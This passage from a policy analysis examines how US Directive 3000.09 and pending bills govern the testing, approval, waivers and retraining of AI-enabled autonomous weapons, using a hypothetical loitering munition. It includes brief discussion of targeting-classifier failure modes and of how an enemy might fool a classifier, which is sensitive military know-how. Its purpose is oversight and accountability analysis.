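The Secretary would have to sort systems into categories by factors such as their autonomy and the consequences of an error, then set requirements for approval, testing, record-keeping and human intervention in each category. The House Armed Services Committee's section does not use the words "function as anticipated", unlike its Senate counterpart (section 8). The department could therefore satisfy the law by writing a different and possibly weaker requirement for planning tools, in the directive or in a separate document. It wouldn't have to suspend any current operation in the meantime.

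Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, gives the main argument for extending the standard to general-purpose AI models in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The military used AI heavily to plan strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, and Clark says planners now ask it to decide which targets to attack and with what. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work. An AI system may consider the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how the system reached its decision.

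Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, agrees that this use of AI "begs for legislative oversight" but warns against constraining it unnecessarily. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, he predicts that it will be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. The House wording is broad enough to give his concern some support. A translation program or a weather forecast can "materially influence" an attack, and full weapons testing for every such tool would be slow and expensive. The proposed categories could prevent that if the department defines them sensibly.

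It is also unclear what the standard would mean for a plan. Testers can check whether a recommended target is a tank, but they can't easily check whether attacking a bridge was better than attacking a fuel depot, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise and experienced officers may disagree. Extending the standard therefore makes the most sense for software that identifies or recommends particular targets, because its errors can be counted and lead to the same unintended engagements as errors inside a weapon. For broader planning tools, the department could start with more modest requirements, such as keeping a record of what the model recommended and whether anyone changed it.

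## Who decides that the standard has been met

Directive 3000.09 doesn't make any one official responsible for declaring that a weapon functions as anticipated. The military service that wants the weapon tests it, DOT&E independently evaluates some weapons, and senior officials approve some before formal development and again before fielding. The example munition needs the senior review, but many other weapons don't, and for some of those only the service judges whether the standard has been met.

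### The steps in order

Under the Department of Defense's directive, the decisions about the munition would come in this order:

1. The Army works out whether the munition needs the senior review. It can ask for advice from the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of staff from the offices involved.
2. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether to approve it. In a smaller program this happens after the preliminary design review, when the munition may exist only as designs and prototypes.
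3. The Army develops and tests the munition. If it is on DOT&E's oversight list, DOT&E evaluates whether the testing gives sufficient confidence that failures are rare and limited enough.
4. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment and the Vice Chairman decide whether to approve it.

All three officials have to approve at each stage, so any one of them can stop the munition. DOT&E and the CDAO have representatives in the working group but no vote. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees developmental testing, votes only before most of that testing takes place.

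The directive calls for both reviews when the department develops a weapon and then fields it. This suggests that a munition bought ready-made would need only the second review. If so, no senior official would have examined the test plan in advance.

### What the officials verify

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, to a standard that fits the possible consequences of an error | Tests assess performance, reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions |
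| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and so is monitoring for changes that could contribute to failures |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the commander's intended limits | No separate check |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate check |
| Correcting behavior | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
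| Operators | The design allows appropriate human judgment | Demonstrations have shown that operators can exercise it, and training is adequate |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The words "function as anticipated" don't appear in either list of items that officials verify. Before fielding, officials verify that tests "assess" the weapon's performance. Tests that accurately measured a very high error rate would satisfy the literal wording of that item. Officials could still reject the weapon, but they would be relying on their own judgment.

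The check on non-targets also comes oddly early. Officials verify that the design accounts for these risks before formal development, when the developers may not yet have trained the final classifier. If range trials later show that the classifier confuses buses with troop carriers, officials would learn of this only through the general items on testing and law.

### Judgment in place of a pass mark

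Suppose the Army flies the reusable drone from section 4 through 400 simulated engagements and it makes one wrong strike. By the method in section 5, that result gives about 91 percent confidence that the munition meets its 1 percent error limit. One official might approve it because 91 percent is close to the conventional 95. Another might refuse because the wrong strike was on a dummy bus. The directive allows either decision. The officials could also order more flights, but extending a test after seeing the result weakens the statistics.

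Three officials may not provide three independent checks. If each had a 50 percent chance of noticing a flaw in the evidence, independently of the others, at least one would notice it 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). If all three rely on the same briefing from the same working group, the chance could be close to 50 percent.

For weapons outside the senior review, the judgment belongs to whoever runs the ordinary purchase. Which outsiders see the evidence depends on two separate conditions:

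| | On DOT&E's oversight list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the senior review | DOT&E evaluates the tests, and three senior officials decide | Three senior officials decide, mainly on the service's own evidence |
| Exempt from the senior review | DOT&E evaluates the tests, and acquisition officials decide | The service tests the weapon, and acquisition officials decide |

The check is weakest for systems in the bottom right cell, which could easily include a cheap homing missile that pursues only targets its operator selected. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering still oversees the missile's developmental testing, but no one outside the ordinary purchasing process has to agree that the results are good enough.

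Deciding whether a weapon is exempt also takes judgment. Department guidance must require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't require anyone outside the service to confirm the reasoning, and unless a service or agency asks, the working group doesn't advise on whether a weapon needs review.

### What a waiver removes

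In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts.

The waiver covers the two approvals and everything in the table of checks above. It leaves several duties in place because they appear elsewhere in the directive:

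- The service must still test the weapon, and DOT&E must still evaluate it if it is on the oversight list.
- The service must still monitor for changes that call for new tests.
- The service must still carry out a legal review.
- Commanders must still use the weapon in ways consistent with its testing and training.

With a waiver, the Army would still need sufficient confidence that the munition functions as anticipated, but senior officials would no longer check whether the Army had grounds for it. For weapons without AI, a waiver also removes the requirement to demonstrate quick reprogramming, because only the senior review imposes it. This munition uses AI, so a separate testing rule would still require the demonstration.

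The 2012 waiver clause, which the Congressional Research Service (2022) quotes, explicitly excluded the legal review from what could be waived. The 2023 clause has no such exception, so a waiver now removes the senior officials' check that a legal review took place, but the service must still conduct one.

The U.S. Congress has since passed *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees of a waiver within 30 days. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and give the waiver's expected duration. Troops could use the weapon before the notice arrives. The law covers waivers "under" the directive, so it is unclear whether it would apply if the Barrier Removal Board from section 2 used its own authority to set aside a testing requirement.

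### The public record of reviews

Searches up to early December 2026 found no weapon that the department has publicly named as approved, rejected or waived under the senior review.

In a primer first published in 2019, the Congressional Research Service wrote that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the review process, as Human Rights Watch quotes it. The reason it gave was that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson went further, telling Breaking Defense that no weapon had been "required to undergo" the review. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review or that every weapon with those features had received a waiver.

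Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon, and gave no explicit reason. At a conference that August, a senior official told the same outlet, "We have started that process," but wouldn't elaborate because the subject was "not unclassified". At least one review had therefore probably begun by then, but its outcome is unknown. The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer no longer contains the sentence about no known reviews, and instead says that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed these weapons.

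*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, part of the defense act for fiscal year 2025, requires an annual report to Congress with separate lists of weapons approved, granted a waiver, under review and not approved. The first report was due by December 31, 2025, and had to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary of Defense considered relevant. The second is due at the end of 2026.

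No copy of the first report has turned up in public, and it is unclear whether the department delivered it on time. The law requires an unclassified report with an optional classified annex, but an unclassified report can go to a committee without being published. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) may therefore have been optimistic in calling the requirement notable for public transparency.

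The list of weapons not approved would be the most informative, because a list of approvals alone can't show whether the review ever stops a weapon. Even all four lists together would reveal little about the standard, since the law doesn't require test results. Representative Ilhan Omar's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*, in the U.S. House of Representatives, proposed adding an assessment of how the department reviews these weapons. It is unconfirmed whether the House adopted the amendment.

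### Fewer independent testers

In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth cut DOT&E to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that no statute required, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The department's fiscal year 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

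The services run the tests themselves, so these cuts don't stop testing, but they reduce the number of people outside the services who can examine it. A smaller office could still concentrate on the riskiest weapons, and a munition that selects its own targets would be a good candidate. But noticing, for instance, that all 60 range flights used the same six vehicles takes time and specialist knowledge.

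Hegseth has also given a new official a large role in testing drones. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a June 29 memorandum, puts one manager in charge of most uncrewed systems, apart from current major programs. The example munition would probably belong to the manager's portfolio, which includes small and medium drones and autonomy software. The manager decides when a system is ready for mass production, oversees operational testing, sets safety certification standards and can halt fielding.

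The manager could help enforce the standard by halting fielding, but also has to get drones to troops quickly. Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "speed of execution is paramount." Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to keep the evaluation of weapons separate from the people buying them. The memorandum mentions neither DOT&E nor Directive 3000.09, so it doesn't settle how the manager's role fits with the existing evaluation and senior review.

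The manager also reports to the Deputy Secretary, who grants waivers from the senior review. Three of the four officials in that review sit on the board that gives the manager direction. This may let those three learn about a munition's problems earlier, but they will also have helped set the schedule that a refusal would disrupt.

The arrangement could change again when the Autonomous Warfare Command (section 2) begins work, which the Pentagon plans for October 2027. Officials are supposed to consult Congress about the command's purchasing powers by December 31, 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Vincent reports, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

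### The dispute over internal review

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the 2023 directive "an inadequate response" to the risks of autonomous weapons. Among other things, they object to the secrecy of the reviews and want limits on the use of waivers. They also ask who determines whether a weapon needs a review.

They also object that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than the old "ensure", and they read the policy paragraph as suggesting that a weapon will be robust enough if the required measures take place. The wording allows that reading, since the paragraph says testing and training "will provide" sufficient confidence. But a Pentagon official told civil society groups that the department had replaced "shall" with "will" only to follow its style guide. If so, the sentence is an instruction to produce good evidence, not a promise that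 the tests will provide it.

The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets, while the 2023 text refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch also fears that the new wording leaves out indirect harm, such as damage to infrastructure that civilians depend on. The official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which answers part of the concern, but a tester who counted only harm to what the munition was aimed at could miss the rest.

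These critics want to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. More testing would not satisfy them. The example munition could meet its 1 percent limit and still violate the first prohibition if choosing a search area doesn't amount to meaningful control over which vehicle the munition attacks.

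Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth on June 12, after the White House ordered the rewrite of the directive. He questioned whether the 90-day deadline left time to analyze the risks to American troops, and he asked for information about any revision that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or limits human judgment. The letter's six questions cover friendly fire, manipulation by enemies, civilian harm and briefings for allies.

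Gallego's most useful point for testers is that an enemy may want an American weapon to hit the wrong thing. If one killed civilians in a country that hosts US forces, that country might restrict access to its bases. Most countermeasures in section 6 help enemy vehicles escape. An enemy trying to cause such a strike might instead fit a farm truck with a pipe and plywood panels so that the classifier labels it a tank. A red team would need explicit instructions to look for such tricks.

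Gallego asked for answers by June 26. He had received none when NOTUS interviewed him that month, and no public reply is known. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

The department argues for speed on the grounds that delay is also dangerous. In the June memorandum on uncrewed systems, Hegseth wrote that adversaries together produce millions of them each year and that the United States has been slow to field its own. He had written in July 2025, in orders that let commanders buy and test small drones themselves, that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. In October 2026 a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy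 when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

Troops under drone attack do suffer from every month of extra testing. But the argument against delay is strongest for weapons that already have a quicker approval route, such as supervised systems that defend a base against drones. The example munition searches for vehicles to attack, and waiting for better evidence would do less harm if commanders had other ways to destroy armor.

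Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, defends internal review by arguing that armed forces have every reason to want reliable weapons. He pointed out in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that commanders' and operators' lives depend on these systems. He also finds it hard to imagine a weapon run by a large language model "surviving the Pentagon's own review process".

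That incentive is stronger for some errors than for others. A platoon will soon complain about a munition that misses tanks or dives on friendly troops, but it may never find out that one hit a tractor 20 km away. The Patriot battery problems in section 6 also show that a known fault can persist for years, even when it endangers friendly pilots. And outsiders can't check whether Horowitz's confidence in the review process is justified while the results remain secret.

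The department could probably release more without helping an enemy. Opponents could use data on how a munition performs against targets under camouflage netting to hide better, so that data is worth keeping secret, but disclosing that three officials approved the munition on a certain date would reveal much less.

### The Senate's testing provisions

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists several options for Congress, including writing the directive's requirements into law, requiring more notifications and restricting funds. The Senate Armed Services Committee chose the first option in its fiscal year 2027 defense bill, which it finished drafting on June 10. Most of the relevant text comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack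 Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

According to Liang, the committee's bill would put the existing senior review into law and set criteria for testing. It would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons it covers function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". A central database would record failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

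This would give one office the responsibility that the directive spreads among several. Putting the standard in statute would also place it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority, and the department could no longer remove it by rewriting the directive. But "ensuring" is a strange task for an evaluator, because DOT&E can report that the munition makes too many wrong strikes, but the developer has to fix the classifier. The office would also take on this larger job with about half its former staff and possibly a third of its budget.

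Some of the bill's other requirements could be harder for the example munition to meet than the standard. Weapons would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack. An operator can't supervise the munition while the enemy is jamming its radio, so its compliance would depend largely on whether automatic limits, such as the 30-minute cutoff, count as a sufficient safeguard.

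None of this sets a passing threshold. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, comes closer. It would require DOT&E to publish testing standards for AI components in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for reliability and robustness, in unclassified form as far as practicable. These benchmarks would let outsiders compare programs, even if each weapon still needed its own error limit. The committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's bill, but it is unclear whether they include the publication requirement.

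The House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. It would require an update of the directive, including the extension to mission planning described in section 7, but it specifies the tests in less detail.

Neither version is law. The committees have sent S. 4784 to the full Senate and H.R. 8800 to the full House, and searches up to early December found no later action on either. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and any bill they haven't passed lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

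## Updates and retraining after the tests

The 299 error-free engagements from section 5 are evidence about one version of the example munition's classifier. Its developers will eventually want to retrain it, perhaps because the enemy has a new troop carrier or because crews have noticed that the munition attacks milk tankers. The retrained classifier will be a different network that nobody has tested in flight.

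### Duties after the operational test

The testing rules in the Department of Defense's directive continue past the initial operational test. They require the department to:

- collect data on the weapon
- test any further change, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded"
- identify new operating states and "other relevant changes"
- monitor for changes in the design or the operational environment that call for more testing

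DOT&E directs the data collection and the tests of changes, now with about half its former staff (section 8).

The directive doesn't define "critical safety features". The munition's arming switch, its 30-minute cutoff and its rule for breaking off at low scores would qualify under almost any reading. It is less clear whether its ability to tell a bus from a troop carrier qualifies, because that is the classifier's ordinary job rather than a separate safety device. A program that didn't count this ability as a critical safety feature could retrain the classifier, then check the switch and the timer without testing the classifier itself. The monitoring duty makes that reading hard to defend, because its aim is confidence that the weapon "will continue to avoid unintended engagements", which for the munition depends mostly on the classifier.

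The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled systems requires a program to decide in advance which events will trigger new tests after fielding. Its test plans must state how often developers train the model and which checks follow each round of training. Testers must also support a way to return to an earlier version, or to a safer mode, if the fielded version performs badly. For example, if each munition stored the previous classifier as well as the current one, a crew could switch back without waiting for the developers.

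A weapon can need new tests when it is put to a new use, even if its software hasn't changed. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. People made that adaptation, but if a commander wanted to use the munition against vehicles on a crowded highway, testers would have to find out whether the software worked in those conditions.

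Counting wrong strikes is a slow way to detect a rise in a munition's error rate. Suppose the rate has tripled from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, and the monitoring team investigates whenever it sees at least four wrong strikes in 100 engagements. This rule would raise a false alarm about 2 percent of the time at the old rate, but would catch the tripled rate only about 35 percent of the time. It also assumes that someone finds out what each munition hit. The team should therefore watch for earlier signs, such as a shift in the classifier's scores or a new type of vehicle in the area. According to Liang, the Senate committee's defense bill would require weapons to record target selection data and logic, which would make these signs easier to spot if the records survived the munition's detonation.

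### Operating states and the transition matrix

An *operating state*, in the Department of Defense's definition, is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A *state transition matrix* describes which states the system can move between. For the munition, with four states, the matrix might look like this, where 1 means that the software allows the move and 0 means that it doesn't:

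| From | To search | To track | To engage | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engage | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Abort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0 between "search" and "engage" is a safety rule that prevents the munition from diving at something it hasn't first tracked. If an update changed that 0 to a 1, testers would have good reason to repeat the whole operational test. Under the directive, changes to the matrix "may require whole system follow-on operational T&E".

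The matrix is much less useful for a retrained classifier. The munition moves from "track" to "engage" when the classifier's score reaches 0.95. The matrix records that the move is possible, but not which objects set it off. Here are some invented figures for the share of tracked objects at which the munition goes on to dive:

| Object being tracked | Old classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
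| Tank | 92% | 94% |
| New wheeled troop carrier | 10% | 88% |
| Bus | 0.1% | 1% |

Retraining fixed the problem with the troop carrier but made the munition ten times as likely to dive at a bus, even though both versions have the same matrix.

Hand-written software can have this weakness too. A programmer who lowered the required score from 0.95 to 0.80 wouldn't change the matrix either. But a reviewer who saw that edit could predict that the munition would attack more readily. A reviewer couldn't make that kind of prediction from a new file of network parameters (section 1).

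The definition of an operating state is arguably broad enough to include the classifier's parameters. Every retraining would then create a new state, and the directive requires additional testing for each new or revised state. This reading would formally close the gap, but a matrix of all the possible settings of millions of parameters would be useless. A more practical approach would be to record how often each kind of object triggers the dive, as in the second table, and compare those rates after every update. Testers could cite the phrase "other relevant changes" to request this, but the rules on extra testing that follow the phrase mention only states and the matrix.

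### Comparing two versions scene by scene

Suppose testers run both classifiers through the same 1,000 simulated scenes. A version passes a scene if the munition attacks a listed vehicle or spares anything else. The old version passes 970 and the retrained one passes 980, which looks like a modest improvement. The paired results show more:

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
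| Old version passes | 955 | 15 | 970 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The retrained version fixed 25 scenes and broke 15. The averages show only the net gain of 10, which would be the same if the retrained version had fixed 10 scenes and broken none.

Of the new version's 20 failures, 15 are ones that the old version didn't have. This matters for a standard based on what people anticipate, because an operator who had learned where the old version failed would expect only the other 5 and would trust the munition in the remaining 15 situations.

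Even the improvement is uncertain. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 40 scenes in which the outcome changed. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15 percent of the time.

The testers should look at each of the 15 broken scenes, starting with what the munition did. Missing a tank under a net makes the munition less useful, while diving at a bus could kill the passengers. The update may be worth having if 14 of the 15 are missed tanks, but probably isn't if five are dives at buses.

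Next they should check how far the scores moved. A tractor whose score rose from 0.94 to 0.96 was already a borderline case, and the munition might have attacked it before the update in slightly different light. A rise from 0.20 to 0.99 suggests that retraining taught the network something wrong.

The testers can then look for what the broken scenes have in common and make new scenes like them. If three show buses at dusk, the testers could generate 300 more with different buses, roads and angles. If the weapon made no wrong dives in those 300, that would support an error rate below 1 percent for buses at dusk in the simulator. The original three can't be used to estimate that rate, because the testers chose them for having failed.

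If developers add the 15 scenes to the training data, retrain, and run the same 1,000 again, the next version may well pass all 15, but a pass on pictures it was trained on is weak evidence (section 3). The Department of Defense's manual calls for the independent test dataset to grow over time, which helps only if developers don't train on it.

Training twice on the same data can produce different models (section 1), so a useful control would be to have the old classifier retrained with no new pictures and count how many outcomes change. If 35 do, most of the 40 changes may have little to do with the new troop carrier. Developers could then train several candidates and choose one that breaks fewer scenes, provided they then test it on fresh scenes.

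This kind of comparison is a regression test. The Department of Defense required regression tests by name in 2012, but the current directive doesn't (section 2). A program could comply today with another method, but it would need a good reason to skip a test that takes an afternoon of computer time.

### Rapid reprogramming against accumulated evidence

The directive calls for AI that engineers can retrain quickly to handle new data and correct unintended behavior. But each retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists the rapid pace of configuration changes among the factors that undermine attempts to generalize from particular tests.

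Advocates of fast updates can answer that the test evidence also weakens when the weapon is left unchanged. Russian forces changed the look of their aircraft to confuse machine vision (section 6), and a classifier trained on the old look can become unreliable even if nobody edits it. Suppose farmers near the front start fitting steel cages to their tractors as protection against drones, and the munition begins to mistake the tractors for armor. Its error rate rises from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100. The fully tested version is now the more dangerous one, and it will keep striking tractors while its replacement is being tested.

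This is a good argument against making every update repeat the original test program, but a weaker one for skipping tests, because the army could instead stop launching the munition where there are caged tractors. The directive already requires commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing. Withholding the munition has military disadvantages, and their severity should determine how much uncertainty about the new version is tolerable.

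Frequent updates also add up. Suppose each new version has a 10 percent chance of exceeding the error limit, and a shortened test catches 80 percent of the bad ones. Only 2 percent of updates would then be bad versions that get through. With an update every month, however, the chance of fielding at least one in a year is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

Testers can check much of the old evidence against the new version, which makes the two demands easier to reconcile. If they recorded the camera feed during the 299 engagements, they can replay the recordings through the retrained classifier. Where it would have issued the same commands throughout, the munition would have flown the same path and hit the same thing, so the old flight counts for the new version. Where a command differs, the team can't tell from the recording what would have happened next and has to fly or simulate that engagement again. If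 20 of the 299 differ, the team has to repeat only those 20.

Replaying the old recordings works only if the camera, airframe and control code are unchanged and the developers did not train the new version on those recordings. It also covers only the conditions of the original flights. If the developers retrained the classifier to recognize a new troop carrier, for example, they need new trials with that vehicle because the old recordings contain no examples of it.

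Engineers can save more time by dividing up the software. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends *code isolation*, which means separating critical software from the rest so that a change to a noncritical part needs only limited testing. Engineers could then quickly release an update to the munition's maintenance log. The classifier can't benefit in the same way, because it is critical and a small change in training data can affect all of its outputs.

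It is also unclear which steps "rapidly" covers. If retraining takes two days and testing takes three months, a demonstration that times only the retraining would make the program look far more responsive than it is. A fairer demonstration would measure the time from when someone reports the caged tractors until crews have a tested replacement.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported on a newer instruction, in effect since September 8, that is meant to speed up software development in general. It encourages using AI to write military software, but a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and keep monitoring performance benchmarks while an AI capability is in use.

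Such records could help fill the gap that Lugo and Davis found in the written guidance on traceability (section 4). But the instruction is mainly about code that AI tools write. A retrained classifier is a file of numbers that a training program produced, and it is debatable whether that counts as an AI-generated change. Human approval would also mean little if the approver saw only that file and not the 15 broken scenes.

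### When a change needs a new senior review

Any change after the operational test calls for appropriate testing, but only some changes send an autonomous weapon back to the senior officials. The Department of Defense requires a new review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. The modified weapon then goes through both stages of the review again. For the munition, the rule might work like this:

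| Change | New senior review? |
|---|---|
| More training pictures of vehicles already on the target list | Probably not |
| The enemy's new troop carrier joins the list | Unclear, since the list grows but still contains only armored vehicles |
| Radar trucks join the list | Probably, because the target set is different |
| Crews may launch over snow | Probably, because the environment is different |
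| A general-purpose model replaces the classifier | Almost certainly, because the algorithms are different |
| The enemy starts using decoys and the munition stays the same | No, because nobody has modified the weapon, though the monitoring duty applies |

Whether retraining triggers a review under the first row depends on what "algorithm" means. The glossary of the Department of Defense's manual defines an algorithm as a mathematical process and adds that "when run on data, it creates a machine learning or AI model". By that definition, retraining produces a new model with the same algorithm, so it would never trigger a review on this ground. The directive seems to use the word differently, because it refers to algorithms being reprogrammed "on new input data". In that sense, retraining does change the algorithm, and the need for a review depends on whether the change is substantial.

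Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, criticize the directive for not defining a "substantial" model update or specifying how often to re-evaluate models that developers retrain or that keep learning. They also warn that repeatedly tuning a weapon for one place can make it perform worse elsewhere, including in environments that its training data covered.

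They are right that the directive does not define "substantially", but they mistake the term for the threshold for revalidation. Under the directive, even a minor update needs appropriate testing, and "substantially" matters only for the senior review. The missing definition is still a serious gap, because the service that wants the update will usually judge whether it is substantial. The manual requires each program to write down its own schedule for re-evaluation but sets no minimum frequency.

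Officials could require a new review if an update changes the outcome in more than, say, 5 percent of a fixed set of scenes. The example update changes 4 percent, so it would not require one. But ten such updates in a row could change up to 40 percent without any one of them exceeding the threshold. The directive compares a modified weapon with the "previously approved" one, so testers should keep the version that officials reviewed and measure each update against it as well as against the previous version.

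A percentage also treats a newly missed tank and a newly attacked bus as equal. Another approach would be to approve a *change plan* together with the weapon. US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to do this for medical devices since 2022, so that a manufacturer can make the changes listed in the plan without a new application for each. A plan for the munition might have four parts:

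1. Developers may add pictures of vehicles already on the target list, but may not change the list or the network's design.
2. Each new version must pass a replay of the recorded flights and a set of fresh scenes.
3. If a version attacks any civilian vehicle that the approved version spared, it goes back to the developers.
4. Any other change goes back to the senior officials.

The directive doesn't mention change plans, but it allows for them because it ties the need for a new review to the scope of the earlier approval. The approving officials could define that scope to include a plan. They would then be approving versions that don't exist yet, so the plan's value would depend on its tests, and developers who know the tests in advance may build versions that pass them and little else. An enemy's behavior is also harder to plan for than conditions in a hospital. Even so, a plan would define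 what counts as a small change before the fighting starts, when nobody is under pressure to call a large change small.

### Weapons that learn during use

A weapon that adjusts its own parameters in the field would change without anyone issuing an update. Such learning is still uncommon (section 1), and public accounts of particular weapons rarely address it. Just Security describes Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator, but doesn't report that it learns in flight. Just Security also found no reports that the United States has deployed any offensive fully autonomous weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list more than 20 military AI systems, many of them deployed, but don't identify any that learns during use. Armed forces have little reason to disclose such learning, so its absence from public accounts is only weak evidence that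 deployed weapons don't do it.

It isn't obvious how the directive would apply to a weapon that keeps learning after it is fielded. Read literally, "any further changes to the system" could include every adjustment the weapon makes to itself. Each adjustment would then need testing, which would rule out learning in the field. The phrase could also be read to cover only changes to the learning method, because the learning itself is part of the design that officials approved. That reading would permit a weapon whose behavior after a month bears little relation to its test results.

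In *Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (2023), two test officials, one from the Pentagon and one from the Navy, wrote that current practice doesn't explicitly account for AI systems that keep learning after they are fielded. They proposed testing throughout a weapon's life instead of in separate stages. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also supports continuous testing, but warns that policy doesn't always allow for it and that contracts may not pay for it. Continuous testing would still be inadequate if a weapon changed faster than testers could evaluate it.

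The "function as anticipated" standard could still apply to a learning weapon if people anticipated the results of its learning rather than each action. Testers could simulate 299 month-long deployments, let the weapon learn in each, and check the resulting versions. If all 299 met the error limit, testers could be 95 percent confident that at most 1 deployment in 100 would produce a version that doesn't. Each check would need about 299 engagements, or about 89,000 in total, which only a simulator could run. The result would depend on how well the simulator reproduced what the weapon might learn from, including an enemy trying to teach it the wrong thing.

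The manual offers little help with this. It requires testers to describe how a system's behavior changes as it learns from its inputs, but it excludes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software learns from the results of its own actions, which is one of the most natural ways for a weapon to learn in combat.

Designers could instead limit what the weapon can learn. The munition might learn to fly better in strong winds while its classifier stayed frozen. Or it might learn only to be more cautious, with ordinary code blocking any change that would let it attack something the tested version would have spared. Such limits would preserve much of the test evidence about wrong strikes, but an enemy could exploit the second limit by teaching the munition to ignore tanks.

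A munition that flies for 30 minutes and then explodes has little time to learn. It would be more useful to collect pictures from many flights, retrain one classifier at a base, and send the new version to every unit. Testers could then check each version before it went out, and the weapon would pose the same problems as any other retrained weapon.
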